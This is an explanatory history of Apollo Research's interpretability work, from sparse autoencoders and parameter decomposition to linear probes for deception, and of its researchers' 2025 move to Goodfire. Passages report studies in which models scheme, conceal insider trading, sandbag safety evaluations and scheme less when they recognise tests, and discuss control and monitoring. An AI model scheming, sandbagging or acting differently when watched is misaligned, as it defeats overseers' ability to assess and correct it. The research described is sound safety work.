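# Apollo Research's 2025 wind-down of interpretability and its researchers' move to Goodfire

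## Apollo's interpretability team and its plans in December 2024

In December 2024 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London, was planning to enlarge its interpretability team. By the end of June 2025 three members of the team had left for Goodfire, a young company that builds interpretability tools. They were Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and Lee Sharkey, who had co-founded Apollo and led the team. In a podcast interview of 3 June, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan (2025) introduced Sharkey as a Goodfire researcher who had recently left Apollo. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), from the same month, lists all three as Goodfire employees and notes that Bushnaq and Braun did most of their work on the paper while still at Apollo.

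Apollo began with two technical programmes, interpretability and evaluations. Interpretability, here short for mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computations inside it. Evaluations test what an AI model can do or tends to do, mainly by observing its behaviour.

### Why Apollo paired the two

Apollo Research (2023) announced its founding on 29 May 2023. Marius Hobbhahn was chief executive, Sharkey led research and strategy, and Chris Akin ran operations. Braun was lead engineer and Bushnaq a research scientist. They studied deception, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not, and hides this from the people overseeing it. Apollo now mostly uses the word "scheming", which it applies when an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or users did not intend.

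The case for running both an evaluations programme and an interpretability programme is that a model that deceives well enough will pass a test of its behaviour. In a longer version of the announcement, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, Apollo Research expected that sufficiently capable models would fool every behavioural evaluation, so an auditor would need some access to the model's internals. In a hiring post later that year, Apollo made the more modest claim that examining internals together with behaviour gives stronger assurance than examining behaviour alone, and called this combination its ultimate goal. The combination also set Apollo apart from ARC Evals, the best-known evaluation group of the time, which the founders described as mostly focused on behavioural tools.

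The founders said that interpretability in 2023 did not work well enough to use on state-of-the-art models. They therefore ran the two programmes side by side and planned to combine them once the interpretability methods had matured. Their first priority in interpretability was to scale up early experiments quickly, then either commit further to the work or stop it.

Apollo had not yet decided whether to be a non-profit, and the announcement listed interpretability tools and paid audits as things it might sell if philanthropic funding fell short. The founders were wary of the incentives that selling them would create and preferred philanthropic or public money.

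### What the team was trying to read

A neural network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Sharkey described to Filan a very small network, of a kind developed at Anthropic, that shows how the two are related and why they are hard to interpret.

Suppose that inputs can have three features (a text mentions a dog, mentions a river, or is in French) and that the network has only two hidden numbers to represent them. It needs six weights, a pair for each feature. One good choice is (1, 0) for the dog, (−0.5, 0.87) for the river and (−0.5, −0.87) for French. Drawn as arrows, these pairs are spaced evenly around a circle. A text with only the dog feature produces the activations (1, 0). To recover the features, the network multiplies these activations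 by each feature's pair of weights and adds the results, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. It then replaces negative numbers with zero, so the output is 1, 0, 0, which is correct. A text with both a dog and a river produces the activations (0.5, 0.87) and the output 0.5, 0.5, 0, which has the right features at half strength. The arrangement works well as long as features rarely occur together.

This overlapping is called superposition. The hypothesis is that real networks also represent more features than they have neurons. If so, studying neurons one by one will be misleading. In the example, the first hidden number is 1 for a dog and −0.5 for either of the other two features, so it doesn't correspond to any single feature.

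A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing the overlap. Researchers record a network's activations on many inputs, then train a second network, the SAE, to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. The SAE learns this dictionary during training. In the example, a successful SAE would learn the three arrows as its dictionary and rewrite (1, 0) as one unit of the dog arrow and nothing else.

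This yields an inventory of activations. As Sharkey told Filan, activations are the results of the computations, and the weights that do the computing are still unexplained. The Apollo team responded by trying to split the weights themselves, an approach now called parameter decomposition. Here it would produce three sets of weights, one per feature, which add up to the original six weights. On a text that mentions only a dog, the network needs just the first set.

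### The team

Before taking up this problem, Sharkey had worked on SAEs as a research engineer at the company Conjecture, according to *Lee Sharkey*, a profile by the research training programme MATS. Braun also lists earlier work at Conjecture on sparse coding, the family of methods that includes SAEs. According to the 2023 hiring post, Bushnaq and Braun were running Apollo's interpretability work with advice from Sharkey, who was then chief strategy officer. By December 2024 Sharkey was also interpretability lead.

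Stefan Heimersheim, Nicholas (Nix) Goldowsky-Dill and Jake Mendel had joined Apollo by May 2024, when they co-wrote its one-year update (*Apollo Research (org)*, Alignment Forum). Heimersheim, who has a doctorate in astronomy from Cambridge, worked on parameter decomposition and on using interpretability to detect deception, according to *Stefan Heimersheim*, a profile by the research organisation FAR.AI. Bilal Chughtai was at Apollo by January 2025, when *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) listed both lead authors as affiliated with Apollo. Mendel had left by then. He joined Open Philanthropy, one of Apollo's main funders, in November 2024, according to the foundation's page *Jake Mendel*.

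Papers from early 2025 show how the team divided its work. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), the first parameter-decomposition paper, credits its core ideas to Sharkey and Bushnaq and most of the experiments to Braun. Heimersheim and Mendel tested its underlying assumption that directions in parameter space correspond to individual computations. The paper on detecting deception was by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, according to ML Anthology's *Chughtai, Bilal*. Only Heimersheim appears on both papers. The three people who went to Goodfire had all worked on parameter decomposition.

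### Three projects and a larger ambition

In the summer of 2024, the team had finished several projects and was choosing what to do next. It published a list of more than 45 project ideas, each with the name of whoever had proposed it. Many concerned SAEs and related methods, including better training, public benchmarks, and the geometry of the features they find. Bushnaq also suggested trying to understand a toy language model completely by writing ordinary code for every mechanism researchers could find in its weights and measuring how well the code performed.

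By winter, the interpretability plan was narrower. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024), dated 13 December, sets out three interpretability projects. Hobbhahn, Sharkey, Akin and the head of governance, Charlotte Stix, signed it.

The first was the new method, which Apollo then called Sparse Parameter Decomposition. The team had spent six months on it and had confined itself to toy models, networks so small that researchers know in advance which mechanisms a method ought to find. Apollo was "cautiously optimistic", reported encouraging results with challenges remaining, and promised an early write-up in 2025. (That write-up renamed the method Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, or APD. The initials SPD now belong to its successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition.)

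The second project used existing techniques to test whether simple classifiers trained on a model's activations can detect when it is deceiving. The preliminary answer was that they could serve as one layer of defence among several but were not reliable enough alone. For the third, a large philanthropic donor had commissioned Apollo to propose a programme of support for the whole field, and Sharkey was preparing a review of open problems to inform it. Apollo did not name the donor, but it was probably Schmidt Sciences, since Apollo's *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the post announcing the finished review, describes the review as a synthesis made on that organisation's behalf.

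Apollo's leaders argued that progress in interpretability had historically come from better methods, and that current methods, including some that Apollo's own staff had helped develop, had many faults. They also said that most research followed directions the frontier AI companies were already pursuing, so few people would be working on anything else if those directions turned out to be wrong. They concluded that an organisation outside the companies should improve interpretability methods and try to break them. "We would like to become that organization," they wrote, and they wanted more interpretability projects and a bigger team.

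Apollo explicitly wanted to expand the team, but the expansion depended on a large funder it had not yet found. The donor behind the third project had commissioned a plan for the field, which did not amount to a commitment to Apollo, and the update mentions no pledge towards the expansion.

### Money and earlier difficulties

Apollo's finances in December 2024 were tight but showed no sign of an emergency. Spending in each of the first three quarters had stayed within 3% of budget, and Apollo had kept an average of nine months' runway (the time it could operate on the money in hand), against its own minimum of six. Its leaders complained that they were still spending a lot of their time on fundraising, at the expense of technical work and management. They wanted recurring commitments of at least a million dollars. They also wanted to hire more people and to pay "less uncompetitive salaries".

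Apollo had already received a start-up grant of $1,535,480 from Open Philanthropy in 2023, for work that the funder's *Apollo Research* describes as focused on interpretability and on detecting deceptive models. *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, Apollo's funding request that year on the grant-making site Manifund, put its salaries at between a tenth and a half of those at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Evan Hubinger, who gave $100,000, wrote that an ideal agenda for a new alignment organisation would look much like Apollo's, and singled out its combination of interpretability with deception evaluations. He worried that Apollo might grow too fast and that a small lab might struggle to get access to the best models.

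By May 2024, Apollo Research had grown from 7 to 15 staff in about eight months. In its update that month, *The First Year of Apollo Research*, it reported that fundraising had taken far more time than expected. It also reported losing some candidates and staff to industry because it could not make offers quickly or match salary expectations (Apollo Research, 2024).

Several of the other problems in that update concerned interpretability. The team had kept its work secret for its first six months, fearing that publication would speed up progress in AI capabilities, and the loss of outside feedback had done more harm than anyone anticipated. It had also tried to build a new framework and an accompanying technique from scratch in about nine months. The technique, the Local Interaction Basis, gave mostly negative results, and the team concluded that it had moved to large models before it was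 confident in its work on toy ones. The decision to keep the next method on toy models for six months seems to reflect that lesson, though Apollo does not draw the connection.

Apollo also regretted not having official advisers until April 2024. It then appointed three, including Tom McGrath, formerly of DeepMind. Two months later McGrath co-founded Goodfire with Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, according to Contrary Research. Apollo's leadership therefore knew one of Goodfire's founders before the company existed, but it is not on record whether this had anything to do with the researchers' later moves there.

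### The plans for evaluations

The evaluations programme was in a stronger position at the start of 2025. Apollo had just tested OpenAI's o1 model before its public release, and the results had drawn wide press coverage. It was expanding its work with the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and starting partnerships with Amazon and Microsoft. Part of its income came from commercial contracts with customers such as governments and AI companies. The May 2024 update describes only one contract in any detail, for deception evaluations that Apollo built for the UK institute. Neither update mentions a comparable customer for interpretability, apart from the donor who commissioned the field proposal.

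The research plan was also more definite. Apollo organised it around safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and identified three that might apply to scheming: the model cannot scheme, it can scheme but cannot do serious harm that way, or its developers can control it even if it tries. Until about November 2024 the team mostly built tests for the first argument. It then found that several frontier models could scheme when the situation encouraged it, so the first argument could not serve as a general defence. The team planned to spend the next six months testing the second, for instance by measuring whether a model could plant a complex backdoor in another AI system or misdirect a safety researcher's work. From roughly the second quarter of 2025 it would turn to the third, designing controls on the assumption that the model is already scheming competently.

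Interpretability still had a place in this plan. Apollo listed among its aims making "white-box" evaluations, which examine a model's internals, a useful and eventually required part of safety assessment. The deception project served that aim directly. Parameter decomposition was still at the toy-model stage and could contribute only later, if it could be made to work on the models Apollo was testing.

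## What the team achieved at Apollo

### Two methods from 2024

In May 2024 the team published two methods for finding features in a network's activations. The first made sparse autoencoders more efficient. The second worked on toy models but failed on language models.

A standard SAE is trained to reproduce a network's activations accurately, so part of its dictionary represents details that barely affect the network's predictions. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs by feeding their output into the rest of the network in place of the original activations and penalising any change in the network's predictions. They called this end-to-end training.

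The team compared SAEs that worsened the predictions of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, by about the same amount. The standard SAE needed 69 features at a time on average and a working dictionary of about 26,000 features, while the end-to-end SAE needed 28 at a time and a dictionary of about 22,000. But the end-to-end SAE's features changed when the team retrained it from a different random starting point. It also disturbed the activations in later layers, so the network might have been reaching the same predictions through different computations. The team fixed most of this by adding a penalty for changes to those later activations. The resulting SAE needed 37 features at a time and a dictionary of 15,000, and its features were at least as interpretable as the standard ones on an automated test. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. The team concluded that standard SAEs partly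 capture structure in the dataset that does little to explain the network's algorithm.

The second method rested on a different guess about how networks store features. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions, and that finding them only requires choosing better axes than the neurons. Their method discards directions in which the activations barely vary, measures how each remaining direction affects the next layer, and discards those with no effect. It then chooses axes meant to make each feature influence as few features in the next layer as possible.

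The method worked fairly well on a small image classifier. In each layer it isolated a single direction that separated animals from vehicles. When the team set that direction to its average value for the correct group, the classifier's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which suggests that they understood the direction's role. On GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a word's position in the text, but most of the others were hard to interpret. Overall, the method's directions were no clearer than those found by principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique. The team suspected that their starting assumption was wrong for language models. Their next method, APD, allows a network to have more mechanisms than dimensions.

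### The case against sparse autoencoders

By 2025 Sharkey thought the SAE approach was in crisis. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, an essay Sharkey based on a talk at Google DeepMind that year, divides the field's history into waves. Until about 2021, researchers mostly studied individual neurons, and they got stuck on neurons that respond to several unrelated things. From 2022 they explained such neurons by superposition and turned to SAEs to undo it. Sharkey argued that this second wave had accumulated problems of its own.

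The most basic problem is that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Braun and colleagues considered the usual definitions in the APD paper. If a feature is any function of the input, then "cat or car" counts as one. If it has to be a property that people can interpret, the definition excludes concepts that people do not yet have.

The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. A small dictionary misses features, while larger ones split them into increasingly narrow ones. There is no natural size to stop at, since a large enough dictionary could give every input its own item. The theory also doesn't explain why related features point in similar directions. For example, the item for Einstein lies close to the items for physics and Germany.

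Practical results were also mixed. A 2025 report by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found SAEs less useful than simple linear probes for detecting harmful requests. Sharkey called the report "the straw that broke the camel's back", but acknowledged that good work with SAEs was continuing.

As a remedy, Sharkey proposes starting from mechanisms, meaning components of the weights, and defining a feature as any property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. This would limit splitting, because the components have to add up to the network's weights. For example, if a layer applies the same linear transformation to every input, a dictionary method can keep dividing this transformation into finer pieces, each active on fewer inputs. Parameter decomposition should find one component and gain nothing by dividing it.

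In the comments, the researcher Adam Shai doubted that parameter decomposition was a new paradigm. Shai rewrote part of Sharkey's argument as a case for "Activation Decomposition" to show how little of it depended on the switch from activations to parameters. Shai also thought that when researchers call features fundamental, they usually mean representations that affect the computation, which is why they test them by intervening on the network. Sharkey replied that the essay had explicitly not called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, or even a third wave. Sharkey said it would naturally resemble the second wave because it was designed to solve that wave's problems, but expected it to clear up confusion over words such as "feature" and "circuit".

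Sharkey had argued that no mechanism can go missing if the components must sum to the original weights. Another commenter asked what happens if researchers can explain many of the components but are left with one large component that they can't. The sum seems to guarantee that nothing is left out, but not that every part will be understandable.

### How APD works

APD starts with a trained network and a set of components, each the same shape as the network's full set of weights and filled with random numbers. Training then adjusts the components towards three goals: they should add up to the original weights (faithfulness), the network should need only a few of them on any one input (minimality), and each should do as little as possible (simplicity).

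Write θ for the original weights, P₁, P₂ and so on for the components, and f(x, θ) for the network's output on input x. Let sᵢ(x) be 1 if APD selects component i for that input and 0 if not. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is then

F + β·M(x) + α·S(x)

where α and β are weightings that the researchers choose and the three terms are:

- F = ‖θ − Σᵢ Pᵢ‖², the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.
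- M(x) = D( f(x, θ), f(x, Σᵢ sᵢ(x)Pᵢ) ), the distance between the original output and the output from the selected components alone.
- S(x) = Σᵢ sᵢ(x) Σⱼ λᵢⱼᵖ, where the λᵢⱼ are the singular values of component i and p is at most 1.

The last term is a proxy for rank. A matrix of rank one responds to a single direction in its input and produces a single direction in its output, which is about as simple as a matrix can be. A matrix of higher rank combines several such operations. Rank takes only whole-number values, so gradient-based training can't reduce it directly. APD instead penalises the matrix's singular values, because the number of non-zero singular values equals the rank.

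Each training step has four stages:

1. A forward pass runs the original network on an input. (In Sharkey's account to Filan, this pass uses the sum of the components, which approximates the original.)
2. A backward pass calculates how sensitive each output is to each weight. Multiplying these sensitivities by a component's own weights and adding up the results gives the component's attribution, an estimate of how much the output would change without it.
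3. APD selects the k components with the largest attributions and runs a second forward pass with only those.
4. A second backward pass adjusts the components to reduce the loss.

In practice k is an average over a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more components than others.

A decomposition can be faithful and need few components for each input, yet reveal nothing about how the original network works. For example, someone could train several unrelated networks, each able to do one of the original's tasks, and use them as components, then add a last component to make the sum match the original. One component would then suffice for each input. Braun and colleagues therefore also require that researchers be able to remove the unused components partly or wholly, in any combination, without changing the output. Checking every combination would take far too long, so APD uses attributions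 as an approximation.

### A worked example

The earlier tiny network for dog, river and French has the weights (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). In its best decomposition, each of the three components keeps one feature's pair of weights and sets the other four to zero, so F is 0.

On a text that mentions only a dog, the network's output is 1, 0, 0. The first output is the dog pair multiplied by itself, so it depends only on the dog weights. The other two are negative before the network replaces them with zero, so a small change in the weights doesn't affect them. For the first output, stage 2 gives 2 for the dog component and 0 for the others. APD then takes a root mean square over the three outputs, which gives the dog component an attribution of 1.15. With k set to 1, APD selects the dog component, which produces 1, 0, 0 by itself, so M is 0. The component has one non-zero singular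 value, 1, so S is 1.

The example also shows why attributions are only estimates. Removing the dog component lowers the first output by 1, from 1 to 0, but the gradient predicts a fall of 2. The gradient is wrong because it treats the effect as a straight line, while the network uses the same weights twice, once to compress the input and once to recover it.

Other decompositions do worse. Keeping the whole network as one component also makes F and M zero, but this component has two singular values of about 1.22, so its S is 2.45 when p = 1. Splitting the weights by hidden number gives two rank-one components. One of them is enough for the dog text, but for a river text the better of the two produces 0, 0.76, 0 instead of 0, 1, 0, so M is above zero unless APD uses both.

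Braun and colleagues ran APD on a network of this kind with five features and two hidden numbers. Standard factorisations such as singular value decomposition could find at most two components in it. APD found all five. Their directions were almost exactly right, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 is a perfect match), but they were only about 89% of the correct length. With 40 features and ten hidden numbers, the similarity was 0.996 and the length about 94%.

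A second toy model had to perform 100 computations with only 50 neurons. For each of 100 inputs, it had to output the input plus the same input with negative values replaced by zero. APD found a component for each computation. The team tested the components by removing half of them at a time. The output changed little if they kept the component for the active input and a lot if they removed it. Some components also did part of a second input's computation, and this was more common when the team spread the 50 neurons over two layers.

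### Limits and later doubts

APD was a proof of concept that Braun and colleagues considered suitable only for toy models. Each component can take up as much memory as the whole network, and in the worst case the number of components grows with the number of weights, so a network with a million weights could require storing a trillion numbers. The researchers expected more efficient versions to be possible and pointed out that training SAEs on every layer of a network also takes a lot of compute.

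APD was also sensitive to its settings. It worked on the five-feature network only after the team calculated attributions from the components rather than from the original network, a change that did not help elsewhere. Sharkey told Filan that the team chose k by searching for a value that gave the known right answer. Nobody can do that with a real language model, so the toy results show that APD can find the right mechanisms, but not that researchers would recognise when it had.

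Filan also worried that mechanisms that are always active together may end up in the same component, as the steering wheel and speedometer might if someone decomposed a car by watching it drive. Sharkey agreed that the inputs need to include cases that distinguish such mechanisms. Filan felt the experiments were mostly about how networks represent features, although APD is supposed to find computations. Sharkey shared this concern and suggested adding a rotation to the middle of the toy network, a step that would apply to every input and correspond to no particular feature.

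The approach depends on mechanisms adding together in the weights. A commenter on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* asked what would happen if two unrelated mechanisms both needed the full value of the same weight. The commenter suggested that with enough such overlaps, the decomposition might collapse into a single component, the original network. The assumption held approximately in the toy models. Braun and colleagues wrote that whether it holds in large networks is an empirical question.

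Later work cast doubt on what the 50-neuron model had learned. In theory, a network can compute more functions than it has neurons if only a few inputs are active at once, which researchers call computation in superposition. The APD team suspected that their model depended less on this sparsity than the theory predicts, so they called what it does "compressed computation" instead. When Sharkey spoke to Filan, Heimersheim's experiments on the question were still inconclusive. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva, 2026) reports that Bhagat and colleagues (2025) later showed that the model does not compute in superposition. Ferreira da Silva trained a version with a loss that punishes large errors more heavily and found that this version likely does.

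The removal tests still show that APD's components had largely separate functions. But the model was supposed to have known mechanisms to check APD against. If it wasn't computing in the expected way, finding 100 tidy components is weaker evidence that APD recovers the mechanisms the model actually uses.

### Probes for deception

The team's other main result of early 2025 applied a much simpler technique to a much larger model. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn trained linear probes, the classifiers from the December 2024 plan, on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. One of their two training datasets contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contained responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations,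 including ones where the model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation.

The probe separated honest from deceptive responses well. Given one of each, it scored the deceptive response higher 96–99.9% of the time, depending on the test. It caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a threshold set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat responses. The researchers still concluded that probes were not yet a robust defence.

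If one response in a thousand were deceptive, a monitor with these error rates would catch nearly all the deceptive ones, but about ten of every eleven alarms would be false, which is one reason for caution. Even so, the probes were far closer to practical use than APD. They worked on a 70-billion-parameter model and addressed the behaviour that Apollo's evaluations programme was testing for.

### The review of open problems

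The third project from the December 2024 plan, the review written on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, came out in January 2025. Sharkey wrote it with 28 co-authors. Six of the 29 were at Apollo, and the others included McGrath of Goodfire and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and several smaller organisations.

The review covers problems with the methods, the difficulty of applying them to particular goals, and the field's social and political questions. Braun and colleagues used it as part of their argument for APD, referring readers to it for a fuller account of what was wrong with SAEs.

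## The 2025 departures, the stated reasons and the reactions

### Who left, and when

Apollo does not appear to have announced the end of its interpretability programme. The departure dates have to come from author lists, staff profiles and a podcast introduction, so they are approximate.

The team was still in place at the end of January 2025. Sharkey, Chughtai, Bushnaq, Goldowsky-Dill and Heimersheim gave Apollo as their affiliation in the open-problems review, which was announced on 29 January according to Sharkey's LessWrong profile. Sharkey had moved to Goodfire by Filan's interview on 3 June, and Braun and Bushnaq were there by the end of that month. Sharkey may have left first, since only Braun and Bushnaq are described in the Stochastic Parameter Decomposition paper as having done most of their work on it at Apollo.

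The three have stayed together. MATS lists Sharkey as a principal investigator at Goodfire, and The Org lists Braun as a member of technical staff there. In May 2026 the three published the group's latest paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), with five co-authors. Sharkey, at least, stayed in the UK when he changed employers, as his profile lists "Goodfire (London)".

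The rest of the team went elsewhere. Mendel had already gone to Open Philanthropy. Heimersheim worked at FAR.AI until February 2026 and is now at Google DeepMind, according to *Stefan Heimersheim*. Chughtai is also at Google DeepMind, according to FAR.AI's profile *Bilal Chughtai*. A 2026 Alignment Forum post lists Chughtai as one of three primary contributors to a paper by DeepMind's interpretability team.

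In about April 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Alignment Forum profile still described him as an interpretability researcher at Apollo, but the newest post on it was about evaluations. The post reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identifies when researchers are testing its alignment. Goldowsky-Dill is no longer on Apollo's published staff list, and no later employer is on record.

Of the interpretability team's seven known members, three went to Goodfire, two eventually joined Google DeepMind, one joined a funder, and the last one's destination is unknown. None of the seven is on Apollo's current staff list. Of the Apollo staff who co-wrote the open-problems review, only Alejandro Ortega, who works on policy, is still there.

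### What Hobbhahn said about priorities

Neither Apollo nor the people who left appear to have given a public reason. Apollo's list of posts about the organisation has nothing between the December 2024 update and a November 2025 statement of its security and communication norms. Sharkey told Filan that the next steps for the method were to make it less sensitive to its settings and get it working on larger networks, but these research goals don't explain the change of employer.

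The nearest thing to an explanation is Hobbhahn's (2025) blog post *What's the short timeline plan?*, published in early January 2025, about three weeks after the update that included a request for a bigger interpretability team. Hobbhahn asked how an AI company should stay safe if it expects to build human-level AI by 2027 and will accept a delay of three months at most. Hobbhahn took the question seriously because 2027 was also Hobbhahn's own median forecast for an AI that could replace a top researcher at such a company.

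The plan assumes that interpretability will have no major breakthrough in that time. It sorts safety work into two layers. The first contains what Hobbhahn thought indispensable:

- keeping models' written reasoning readable, and monitoring both the reasoning and the actions
- controls that work even if the model is scheming
- a much better understanding of why and when models scheme
- evaluations and security

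Fundamental interpretability research is in the second layer. Hobbhahn wanted people to continue it, but wrote that, with so little time, "figuring out the fundamentals first is too risky of a bet".

The first layer did include some interpretability. Hobbhahn recommended linear probes as monitors, since a company could run thousands of them at almost no extra cost, and complained that nobody had tried very hard to make them work in practice. By this standard, of Apollo's two technical interpretability projects, the deception probes were urgent and parameter decomposition was a long-term bet, though Hobbhahn doesn't make this comparison himself. His post was a personal view addressed to AI companies and doesn't discuss Apollo's own team. He thanked Braun, among others, for comments on it.

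Hobbhahn discussed the subject again after the departures, in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded on 19 September 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Asked how scheming compared with other research areas, Hobbhahn said that AI safety as a whole could absorb a hundred times more people, but that in relative terms mechanistic interpretability was "probably slightly overrepresented", as were evaluations of what models are capable of. Hobbhahn called scheming Apollo's "main thing". The vacancies Hobbhahn described were for people to design scheming experiments, build software to run them, make demonstrations for policymakers and handle security.

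The work was urgent because researchers might have only a short time to study scheming easily. Models had just become capable of scheming, and their written reasoning was still mostly readable, but later models might hide their scheming better. In an earlier interview with Prospect magazine, Hobbhahn had said that Apollo was investing in both interpretability and behavioural tests.

### Weighing the possible reasons

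Lack of money could explain why the team never grew, since there is no sign that Apollo found the large funder it was looking for in December 2024. Money is a weaker explanation for why the team disappeared, because Apollo's finances that winter did not obviously force it to close a programme it wanted to keep. Apollo's low salaries may also have mattered, but none of the three researchers has said so.

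There is more evidence for a change of priorities. Hobbhahn's two statements agree with each other and with what Apollo did next. They also fit Sharkey's forecast for the method. He told Filan that a version that works on large models might take "anywhere between three months and three years". Three years from June 2025 is the middle of 2028, later than the date Hobbhahn was planning for.

People disagree about whether short timelines count against this kind of research. If AI progress is fast because AI has begun to automate research, the same systems could do decades' worth of interpretability work in months, and the shorter deadline would matter much less. The opposing view is that a head start by human researchers is worth little if AI will soon repeat their work in a few days. The first AI systems able to do the work might also be scheming and sabotage it, which makes preventing sabotage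 more urgent than starting interpretability early. A short deadline doesn't seem to make interpretability useless, but an organisation with room for only one large project could accept that and still choose to work on scheming.

Others also doubted interpretability itself. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in May, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that years of effort had failed to provide insight into how AI behaves. They noted that Google DeepMind had announced in March that it was giving the field a lower priority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been more optimistic in April, hoping for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years, but even that was later than Hobbhahn's date.

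Such doubts might have influenced Apollo's leaders, since after two years the team's most ambitious method still worked only on toy models. But disillusionment with interpretability can't be why the researchers left, because at least five of the six who were at Apollo in January 2025 continued working on it elsewhere.

Sharkey, Braun and Bushnaq's move to Goodfire is best explained by what the company could offer. Goodfire announced a $50 million funding round "to advance AI interpretability research" on 17 April 2025, less than seven weeks before Filan's interview appeared. The round was more than thirty times the size of the start-up grant Apollo had received from Open Philanthropy. The timing fits this explanation, although the three may have agreed to move before the announcement.

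The most likely account combines two of these explanations. Apollo's leaders prioritized scheming and found no separate funding for interpretability, which would take longer to produce results, while Goodfire had plenty of money and worked only on interpretability. This is an inference, and the public evidence doesn't establish who acted first. Apollo may have decided to stop the work before the researchers looked for new jobs, or the researchers may have left and Apollo decided not to replace them.

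### Apollo after the departures

Apollo did not rebuild its interpretability team. On its website, it sums up its 2025 work as evaluations for all the major AI companies, a study with OpenAI on training models not to scheme, an analysis of the risks when companies use their own models internally, and a playbook to help governments prepare for losing control of advanced AI. Interpretability doesn't appear in that summary or in the entries for 2023 and 2024.

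The OpenAI study ran into the problem that had led the founders to want interpretability. According to the 80,000 Hours interview, the training greatly reduced scheming but did not eliminate it. The models were also getting better at recognising tests, and they tended to scheme less when they thought they were being tested.

On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company committed to a stated public purpose (*Apollo Research is becoming a PBC*, 2026). Demand for its safety research and evaluations was growing quickly, and Apollo thought a non-profit would struggle to meet it. The investment firm 50Y led its first funding round, which was oversubscribed. Philanthropy would continue to fund some of its governance work and research.

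To protect its mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director independent of the company and its funders. It will reserve a second if the board grows to six. These directors may put the mission before other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasting AI progress.

Apollo built monitoring software for AI agents that write code, instead of the interpretability tools its founders had considered selling. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), the software, called Watcher, can block an agent's action as it happens or help a company analyse failures afterwards.

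Apollo now calls its main research programme the "Science of Scheming". Evaluations, previously its top priority, have moved to second place. Apollo's reason is that they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". It wants to know whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail. One current project tests whether misalignment gets worse as models spend longer training on extended tasks with reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. The update also describes monitoring and governance teams, but no interpretability programme.

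Apollo Research still doubts that outsiders can judge a model by testing the finished product. In September 2026 it argued that external evaluators should be embedded in AI companies with the same access as employees, because testing only the final version could not have caught recent incidents that began earlier in development. In 2023 the founders had expected to solve the problem by looking inside the model, but Apollo now wants to observe more of the model's training and use.

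### Goodfire as a home for the work

Apollo had wanted to become an organisation outside the frontier AI companies that would both improve interpretability methods and try to break them. Goodfire partly fits that description. It is a public benefit corporation, as Apollo now is, and does not compete to build the most capable general-purpose models. McGrath left Google in March 2024 and started a company to make interpretability "useful", according to Contrary Research.

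The move to Goodfire also let the researchers pursue a direction that the large companies were not leading. In January 2025 Goodfire released sparse autoencoders for two of Meta's Llama models. Two weeks later Braun, Bushnaq and Sharkey published their case against relying on such tools. Goodfire hired all three within months, which suggests it was not interested only in defending its existing technology.

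Goodfire is not financially separate from the frontier companies, though. Anthropic invested in its April 2025 round, which Menlo Ventures led, but a minority stake doesn't give Anthropic control of the research. In February 2026 B Capital led a $150 million round that valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. In the announcement, Goodfire named Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the biomedical research organisation Arc Institute among its partners. It also reported finding a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by working out how a biological model made its predictions.

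Investors who invest this much will expect products that sell, so Goodfire faces the commercial incentives that had worried Apollo's founders. Goodfire can easily justify improving its methods, but publishing evidence that they fail is harder for a company whose customers pay for them. Apollo had wanted to do both, but as a non-profit it had not found the money to do either on the scale it planned.

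### Reactions, and the dispute over training

The move drew little public comment. Filan mentioned it in one sentence before turning to the method, and there seems to have been no wider debate, perhaps because nobody had announced the move.

Goodfire did become controversial in February 2026, over a different part of its work. It had begun using interpretability to influence what models learn, as well as to study them afterwards. Goodfire reported that this had halved a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Its founders Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath call the wider approach "intentional design" and explain it in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution.

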